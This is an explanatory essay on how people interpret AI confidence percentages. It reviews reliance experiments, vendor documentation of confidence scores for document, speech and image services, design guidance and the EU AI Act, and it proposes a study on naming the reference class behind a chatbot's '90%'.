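*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 126 people identified photographs as New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They answered alone, saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. Its confidence varied by up to 15 points from photograph to photograph. Participants did ten practice photographs, answered a survey and then did 30 more without learning which answers were right.

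After the practice round, the researchers asked participants whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI and 11 of the 42 with the overconfident one answered correctly, slightly worse than guessing among three options. They could not reasonably have done much better, because they had no feedback and ten photographs are too few to detect a gap of 10 points anyway. An AI that is right 80% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of getting seven or fewer out of ten right.

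In a second experiment, another 126 people got help during the practice round. They read a statement about the AI's calibration, learned after each photograph whether their answer was right, and saw the AI's overall accuracy at the end. The statement for the overconfident AI explained confidence as a frequency, giving the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time. The table gives the results for the 30 later photographs.

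| Average confidence | Adopted the advice, no help | Gain in accuracy, no help | Adopted the advice, with help | Gain in accuracy, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40.5% | 6.5 points | 44.9% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57.0% | 11.9 points | 58.8% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 69.6% | 7.2 points | 46.1% | 8.0 points |

Without help, a 10-point change in the average displayed confidence changed how often people took the advice by 13 to 17 points, although the advice was equally accurate. The response was much weaker in the survey experiment with 5,151 people, who had no decision to make and rated accuracy almost the same at high and low confidence.

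When the researchers explicitly told participants that the AI was underconfident or overconfident, about three quarters recognised it. But this help didn't significantly improve accuracy in any group. People with the overconfident AI became less likely to accept its wrong advice but more likely to reject its right advice. People with the underconfident AI should have adopted its advice more often after learning that it was more accurate than it claimed, but the rise from 40.5% to 44.9% was not significant. Li and colleagues attribute the result to a loss of trust in the AI's predictions as well as in its confidence.

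The explanation may also have caused some of the excess caution. Its example described a gap of 20 points, but the real gap was 10. Someone who applied the example to a displayed 80% would read it as 60%, which is below both the AI's true success rate and the 65% that people achieved on these photographs unaided. Given what they had read, they would be right to trust their own judgement over the AI's. The experiment can't separate this effect from a general loss of trust, or the effect of the frequency explanation from that of the feedback.

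Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right on ten of them. The advice came with a statement that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident. The researchers avoided percentages because people interpret the same figure differently. They note that one earlier study treated 75% as high confidence and another treated it as medium.

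Fregosi and colleagues called advice calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. Calibrated advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points, and miscalibrated advice raised it by 2. These categories differ from calibration in the sense of confidence matching how often the system is right. When a system calibrated in that sense says "90%", it is wrong one time in ten, and Fregosi and colleagues would count each of those errors as miscalibrated. Each participant also saw both kinds of advice mixed together from the same system, so the experiment compares advice whose confidence happened to point towards the truth with advice whose confidence happened to point away from it.

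The rest of the results fit people simply following the label. Automation bias, a measure that rises when people abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one, was 0.14 for calibrated advice and 0.46 for miscalibrated advice. It was also 0.14 for low-confidence advice and 0.46 for high-confidence advice, because the AI's wrong answers in the calibrated group are the ones with low confidence. The measure for rejecting right advice was also similar for miscalibrated advice (6.29) and low-confidence advice (5.96). A value above 1 means that people rejected right advice more often than they took it.

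Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants could sense miscalibration, because they rated calibrated advice slightly more useful than miscalibrated advice (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). A simpler explanation is that someone who has solved the puzzle can see that a confident wrong answer is wrong. The confidence label had a larger effect on these ratings, which were 2.48 for high confidence and 1.87 for low.

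If people respond predictably to confidence labels, a developer could choose labels for their effect on users' decisions. *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes research in which people tended to ignore advice given with middling confidence, even when the AI had better grounds for its answer than they did. Advice with exaggerated confidence helped them more. Fregosi and colleagues object that this could be dangerous in high-stakes decisions, where users may not notice the exaggeration. A 90% chosen to make people act correctly also wouldn't be the success rate for any reference class.

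### Learning from feedback

People can learn what an AI system's confidence levels mean if they find out often enough whether it was right. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this with 200 people over 50 rounds. In each round, participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw the AI's answer about which colour had more dots and its confidence level, and judged whether the AI was right. They then learned the outcome and earned a cent if they had judged correctly. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the confidence level was the only useful clue.

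The AI was right half the time in all four conditions, but the relationship between its confidence and its correctness differed. The second column of the table is calculated from the distributions that Li and Steyvers used to generate the confidence levels, and the other two columns give the share of correct judgements.

| Condition | How often an AI answer marked 60% was right | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 41–50 |
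|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 1% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | nearly 100% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (low confidence when right) | 4% | 42% | 69% |

The same "60%" could mean the AI was almost certainly right or almost certainly wrong, and most people adjusted to whichever was true within 50 rounds. They had more trouble when higher confidence meant lower accuracy. In that condition, 44% of participants did not reach 60% accuracy in the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the others.

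Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula that converts the displayed confidence *c* into the success rate *v* that the person expects:

ln(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × ln(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly they respond to its confidence. If *b* is 0 and *w* is 1, the person takes the displayed figure at face value. At the start, the estimated averages were 0.60 for *b* and 0.69 for *w*, so a typical participant read 30% as about 50%, 50% as about 65% and 90% as about 89%.

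After each round, the person compares the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if not) with *v*, and moves *b* and *w* by a fraction of the difference. If a typical participant sees a 90% answer turn out wrong, then at the learning rates estimated for the overconfident condition, *b* falls from 0.60 to 0.19 and *w* from 0.69 to 0.59. The person now reads 90% as about 82%, and 60% as about 61%, down from 71%, so a mistake at one confidence level changes how they read the others. The formula matched 75% of participants' judgements.

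Feedback gives users a reference class, the answers they have seen, even if the display doesn't name one. This is the closest equivalent to the experience with rain that lets people use a forecast they can't define. But learning was unusually easy in the dots experiment, because someone who knew the pattern could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time. Real confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones much less sharply. A user who saw 50 chatbot answers marked 90% and kept a perfect count of the correct ones would still know the success rate only to within about 8 percentage points.

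The class also consists of whatever the user happened to ask about. Take the earlier invented chatbot that marks every answer 90% and is right on 95% of geography questions and 70% of medical ones. A user who has checked 50 of its geography answers will have learned, correctly, that 90% on those questions means about 95%. If she then asks about the two medicines, she will expect 95% and be off by 25 points, more than if she had never had any feedback and believed the display. The formula has no term for the topic, so a person who learned this way would apply the full adjustment to medical answers. The error would last, because she is unlikely to find out whether the medical answer was right. Li and Steyvers didn't test a change of topic, but they expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing.

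People might instead adjust for the new topic by guessing how hard it is. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) models people as predicting an AI system's success on a task from the system's general ability and the task's difficulty. Success on a hard task is then strong evidence of ability, and failure on an easy one is strong evidence against it. Under this model, a user who has watched the chatbot answer obscure geography questions will expect it to handle a simple question about a common painkiller. This inference works for pupils because the same questions tend to be hard for all of them. It is less safe for language models, which can fail at tasks people find easy, as with the miscounted Ds in "DEEPSEEK". A user who sees the chatbot fail to spell could also stop trusting its good medical answers.

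### What people infer from a chatbot's wording

Chatbots often give no percentage, so readers have to judge from the text how likely an answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared these judgements with the models' token probabilities. Its 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia. The researchers chose the questions to cover low and high token probabilities about evenly, so the models got only 50% to 63% right.

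With the models' ordinary explanations, people generally overestimated accuracy on the exam questions. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | AUROC of the model's token probabilities | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' internal figures contained information that their explanations left out. In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin by writing they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanation. People's estimates followed the wording closely. They also rose with length, although longer explanations didn't help people separate right answers from wrong ones. The painkiller reply, with its ten claims, might therefore seem more trustworthy than a one-line verdict from the same model, even though it contains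 more claims that could be wrong.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which the wording matched the token probability, to simulate a model that expresses its real confidence. This narrowed the gap between people's estimates and the model's figures, but people's own answers to the exam questions didn't become more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to do better than the model, so recognising a doubtful answer didn't help them find the right one. Unlike a patient who can ring a pharmacist, they couldn't ask an expert.

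These models are old, and newer ones may explain themselves differently. The researchers asked everyone to estimate the probability that the given answer was correct. The experiment therefore shows how people estimate the probability of a named event, but not which event they would assume "90%" referred to if a chatbot displayed it without naming one.

### Varying only the stated class

None of the experiments described here varies only the stated reference class. Li and colleagues came closest with their explanation of calibration, but they varied it together with the feedback.

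1. Collect answers marked 90% from one chatbot, some about geography and some about medicines. Select them so that 90% are right in each topic and in a mixed test set. The statements in the next step are then all true, and any difference in reliance can't come from a difference in accuracy.
2. Show each participant one answer with "90% confident" and, at random, one of three lines below it. The first says that 90% of this chatbot's answers with this rating were right in a general test. The second says the same about its answers to questions on this topic. The third is a neutral sentence of equal length that names no class.
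3. Ask for a decision with something at stake, such as taking the answer or paying a small part of a bonus to look it up.
4. Only then ask how many of 100 such answers the participant would expect to be right, and what the 90% is a percentage of, first in their own words and then from a list.

Participants have to make the decision before they answer the questions, because being asked what a number means could make them think harder about it. They also need the option of looking things up, because Agarwal and colleagues found that people put in less effort when an AI prediction was confident, and the drop in effort should be largest among readers who think the chatbot has already checked.

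The main comparison is between topics. Someone who understands "in a general test" has more reason to check an answer about medicines than one about capital cities, since a general test may contain few medical questions. Someone who reads the line that refers to this topic has no such reason. If the lines change how much people rely on medical answers but not on geography answers, people are taking into account which class of questions the 90% refers to. If the lines change neither people's decisions nor the number of answers they expect to be right, people are ignoring the class or misunderstanding it, and the last question in step 4 would help to tell which. A separate set of lines could vary the target event by saying that 90% of the claims in an answer are right.

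Such an experiment would have to be large. If about 70% of people take the answer, it needs about 330 people per line and topic to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two lines, and about 1,300 to detect a 5-point difference. Planning for the 5-point difference seems safer. In Li and colleagues' experiment, changing the number by 10 points moved adoption by 13 to 17 points, and changing only the small print below it would probably have a smaller effect. People who disagreed about the meaning of a chance of rain also differed by only about 5 points in when they would take an umbrella.

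## How documentation, design guidance and law define the percentage

To run this experiment on its own chatbot, a company would first have to decide what the chatbot's 90% refers to. Companies that sell older kinds of AI service already publish definitions of their scores for software developers. These services include speech recognition, image labelling and document extraction, which finds fields such as the date and total on an invoice. Most of the definitions state a target event, but hardly any state a reference class.

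### Documents

AWS's *Best Practices* for Textract, Amazon's document extraction service, defines a confidence score as the probability that a prediction is correct. AWS suggests that a customer archiving handwritten notes might accept scores as low as 50%, while one making financial decisions might require 90% or more. The 90% threshold keeps errors below one in ten only if the scores are calibrated on that customer's documents, but the definition doesn't say which documents the probability applies to.

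The percentage can also cover more than a customer expects. According to AWS's reference entry *confidence*, the score for a piece of text covers both the recognised text and the points that mark its position on the page. A customer who needs only the words can't tell whether a low score reflects doubt about the words or about their position.

Microsoft's *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores* explains a field's score as a frequency, with a value of 0.95 meaning that the prediction is likely correct "19 out of 20 times". This resembles the "days" reading of a rain forecast, but Microsoft does not specify what the 20 are. They could be 20 invoices from this customer, 20 fields with the same score across all customers, or 20 attempts at the same invoice.

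The event that the score refers to is also unclear for custom models, which customers train on their own documents. Microsoft says that a field's score reflects the model's confidence in the position of the value, and advises customers to combine it with a separate score for reading the text. If both scores are 95% and calibrated, the chance that the program found the invoice total and read it correctly is between 90% and 95%. Since a software version dated November 2024, the field score has included the text-reading scores. A cut-off that a developer chose under an earlier version may therefore apply to a different event.

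Microsoft does name a reference class for a second number, the accuracy score that some custom models receive after training. The score estimates how well the model can predict a labelled value on a "visually similar" document. But Microsoft warns that documents that look similar to people can still differ for a model, so a customer can't tell by eye whether a new invoice belongs to the class. It advises comparing the accuracy score with the confidence score. High accuracy with low confidence suggests that the new document differs from the training documents, so the accuracy score may not apply to it.

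For tables, Microsoft gives separate confidence scores to each cell, each row and the whole table. A row can score poorly even if one of its cells scores highly, because another cell may be wrong. If a cell was usually empty in the training documents, the model can leave it empty with high confidence. In its documentation for another product, AI Builder, Microsoft says it calculates confidence partly from how often a field had a value in the training samples.

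### Speech and images

A speech recognition score can apply to one word or to a whole transcript. Google Cloud's *Enable word-level confidence* gives the example "how old is the Brooklyn Bridge", with a score of 0.984 for the transcript and scores from 0.969 to 0.988 for its six words. If the word scores are probabilities, the chance that all six words are right is at most 0.969, and about 0.90 if errors are independent, so the transcript's score is too high to be that chance. It is close to the average of the word scores, 0.983.

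AssemblyAI's *How are word/transcript level confidence scores calculated?* confirms that at least one speech recognition company averages word scores to get a transcript's score. If the word scores are calibrated, a 100-word transcript with a score of 90% should contain about ten wrong words. In a doctor's dictated instructions, an error in the word "not" could reverse the meaning. Google Cloud's *google.cloud.speech v2.types.SpeechRecognitionAlternative* defines a higher number as a greater estimated likelihood that "the recognized words are correct", which sounds more like the probability that the whole transcript is correct than an average.

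Other definitions do not treat the score as a probability. According to Microsoft's *RecognizedWordUnit.Confidence Property*, which covers speech recognition in Windows programs, a score of 0.8 means only that the word is more likely to be right than lower-scoring alternatives for the same recording, not that it has an 80% chance of being right. Ragsdale's *Introducing Confidence Scores* says much the same about the document extraction service of her company, LandingAI, and recommends 0.95 as a starting threshold.

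Ragsdale gives the example of a lender that skips human review of a loan application if every part of it scores above 0.95. Because the score isn't a probability, the lender can't tell from the threshold how many wrong figures will get through. Ragsdale also suggests that a record of high confidence could help a company explain its automated decisions to regulators. The record would show that a value had passed the cut-off, but the company would still have to check a sample of such values to learn how often they are right.

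Documentation for image labels usually defines the event that the score refers to. In AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*, a beach photograph gets 99 for "Water" and 35 for "Palm Tree", and each score is the probability that the label is correct. Microsoft similarly describes an image tag's score as the likelihood that the detection was accurate. Google Cloud's *AnnotateImageResponse* is vaguer, calling a label's score the "overall score of the result". The older field that this score replaced was more specific. For a picture of the Eiffel Tower, it gave the confidence that the picture contained a tower.

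| Service and score | Target event | Reference class |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, documents | The prediction is correct | Not stated |
| Microsoft, document fields | The prediction is correct | "20 times", not specified |
| Microsoft, document accuracy | The model predicts the labelled value | Visually similar documents |
| Ragsdale, documents | None, the score ranks results | Not stated |
| Google Cloud, speech | The recognised words are correct | Not stated |
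| AssemblyAI, whole transcripts | A word is correct, on average | The words of the transcript |
| Microsoft, Windows speech | None, the score ranks results | Alternatives for the same recording |
| AWS, images | The label is correct | Not stated |
| Microsoft, images | The detection is accurate | Not stated |
| Google Cloud, images | Not stated | Not stated |

The companies leave the last column blank because a seller with thousands of customers can't give one success rate for results scored 95%. A bank's typed forms and a museum's handwritten letters would have different rates. AWS recommends that customers who use its service to moderate images measure accuracy on their own data. Microsoft's *Characteristics and limitations for using Image Analysis* advises customers to collect images that people have labelled and use them to choose a threshold.

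AWS can also send a customer's results to human reviewers, either the results that score below a cut-off or a random sample. Customers need the random sample to learn how often results scored 95% are right, because reviewing only low scores can't show this. A chatbot provider could do the same with its users' questions, if its privacy rules allow. It has less reason than these companies to leave unstated which cases its percentage refers to, because it receives the questions and decides what its users see.

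### Chatbots

Consumer chatbots have generally not shown a confidence score beside their answers. Microsoft's online gallery of design examples includes Google's Gemini, which cites sources and helps users double-check a response, and Hugging Chat, which displays a notice that its content may be inaccurate or false.

Users can still ask for a percentage. The forum post *Tip* describes instructing ChatGPT to end every reply with "Confidence: X%", without defining what the percentage referred to. When asked whether answers it marked X% were right X times out of 100, ChatGPT replied that the figure was a heuristic internal signal, and gave that reply a confidence of 90%. It then wrote that a model claiming 90% might be right only 70–80% of the time, again with a confidence of 90%.

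This is an anecdote about one conversation, and ChatGPT's account of its own percentages is neither good evidence of how it produces them nor an official OpenAI definition. A more careful instruction could ask for the probability that every statement in the reply is correct. That would specify the event the percentage refers to, but it wouldn't supply a reference class, because a chatbot doesn't normally have a record of which of its earlier replies were right.

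### Advice for designers

*Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of Google PAIR's People + AI Guidebook for designers of AI products, calls numeric confidence displays risky because they assume that users understand probability. Its alternatives include categories such as high, medium and low, each with a recommended action, and a list of several possible answers. It advises designers who do show a number to give users enough context to understand it. The chapter's concern is that novices may not know whether 80% is high or low, which is a different problem from not knowing what it is 80% of.

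The chapter's examples do not resolve that second problem. An imaginary plant app labels one photograph "Poison oak (80%)", and the app's general description states that it categorises images "with 80% confidence on average". The first figure is about one plant and the second is an average over many photographs, but neither is a success rate. In another example, a running route has a "93% run match". This figure describes how well the route fits the runner's request, so no clear event could show it to be right or wrong.

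Google PAIR comes closest to naming a reference class in its advice on introducing an app to new users. Its example is a plant app whose training examples are 75% native to North America and 25% from South America. Telling users this may help them decide how far to trust the app. A hiker in Brazil would learn that it had trained on fewer South American plants, but not how often it is right about them. The chapter also recommends testing confidence displays with users and suggests four questions about trust, satisfaction and how the app reached its recommendation. Designers could add one about what users think the percentage refers to.

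Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu reviewed about 50 papers for Microsoft in 2024 in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*. They advise designers to convey uncertainty through wording or highlighting, and to explain that a model's uncertainty can correlate with the likelihood of an error without equalling it. They also observe that most research on reliance treats an AI output as fully right or fully wrong, although generated text, such as the painkiller reply with its ten claims, can be partly right.

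One experiment in the review suggests that which event a probability refers to can matter more than how the probability is displayed. Vasconcelos and colleagues highlighted parts of AI-suggested code for programmers. Highlighting the tokens to which the model had given a low probability was no better than highlighting nothing. Highlighting the parts that a programmer would probably have to edit made people faster, and their finished code did better in tests. The second kind of highlight was more useful because programmers needed to know where to make changes.

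Passi and colleagues also discuss when it is appropriate to rely on an AI system. If a person is right 60% of the time at some task and the system is right 99.999% of the time, the person should follow the system when unsure, even if it turns out to be wrong in that case. This standard depends on success rates for a reference class, meaning tasks of the same kind. Yet neither this review nor the Google chapter recommends that designers name the class when they display a percentage.

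### The duty to declare accuracy in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to report how accurate those systems are. Under Article 15, the instructions for use must declare the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Article 13 specifies that this is the level that the provider tested and that users can expect, and requires the instructions to describe any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. When appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for the specific people or groups on whom it will be used.

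These provisions concern a system's stated accuracy, and sometimes its accuracy for a group of people. Neither article requires a provider to say how likely a single output is to be right. Article 13 groups people, not questions, so a provider could report results for children and adults without reporting separate results for questions about combining medicines.

Article 13 requires, where applicable, information that helps deployers, the organisations that use the system, to interpret its output. If the output includes a percentage, this information should arguably explain what the percentage refers to. But it is written for deployers, and the applicant or patient affected by the output may never see it.

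The duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk because a user asks it about a painkiller. A program sold to advise patients on combining medicines might count as a medical device, and the duties could then apply to it.

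### Three ways to word the medicine answer

A provider therefore has a lot of freedom in what to print under the reply about the two medicines. The three possibilities below use the earlier invented figures, in which 900 of 1,000 medical answers marked 90% were right, including 140 of the 200 about combining medicines.

- "90% confident."
- "Pharmacists checked 200 of this chatbot's answers about combining medicines. They found no mistakes in 140 of them."
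- "You can take these two medicines together (95%). Leave two hours between them (80%). The blood pressure tablet can cause a dry cough (85%)", and so on for all ten claims.

The provider can print the first wording without any data by copying a number from the model. To support the number, it would need checked answers such as the 1,000 above, and even with those, the number would be 20 points too high for this user. The wording also does not prevent any misreading, including the belief that the chatbot has already checked its answer.

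The second wording requires 200 checked answers on this topic, all with the same internal score as the new answer, although the provider doesn't have to print that score. At three minutes per answer, a pharmacist would need ten hours to check them, and the margin of error would be about 6 points. The provider would have to repeat the work whenever it changed the model. Stating the sample size also lets users see when too few answers were checked. They can tell that "no mistakes in 4 of 5" is weaker evidence than "no mistakes in 140 of 200", but they couldn't judge the strength of the evidence from "80%" alone.

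Naming the class removes much of the ambiguity, but someone who skims this wording might see "pharmacists checked" and think that a pharmacist had checked the answer on the screen. The provider could add that nobody has checked this answer. The count of answers without mistakes may also be the wrong one for a user who only wants to know whether the combination is safe, since it excludes answers that are right about safety but contain a mistake about side effects.

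For the third wording, the provider needs to have a rule for splitting answers into claims and to judge whether each claim is right. If each of the 200 checked answers has ten claims, the provider gets 2,000 verdicts, but only about 200 on each kind of claim, such as safety or timing. Users may still not realise how much less likely it is that all ten claims are right than that any one of them is.

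Percentages beside medical claims can also be misread as medical risks. In "can cause a dry cough (85%)", the 85% is the chance that the statement is true, but a patient could easily think that 85% of people who take the tablet get a cough. Likewise, "You can take these two medicines together (95%)" could suggest that the combination harms one patient in twenty. A column headed "chance that this statement is correct" would make this mistake less likely.

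It may be best to tell the user with the two medicines how often the chatbot has been right about the kind of claim they are about to act on: "Pharmacists checked 200 of this chatbot's answers about combining medicines and found that 188 were right about safety. Nobody has checked this answer." This gives the target event, the reference class and the sample size, and makes the user less likely to think the answer has already been checked. The rate still covers everyone who asks about combining medicines, so it may be too high for a user with kidney disease.
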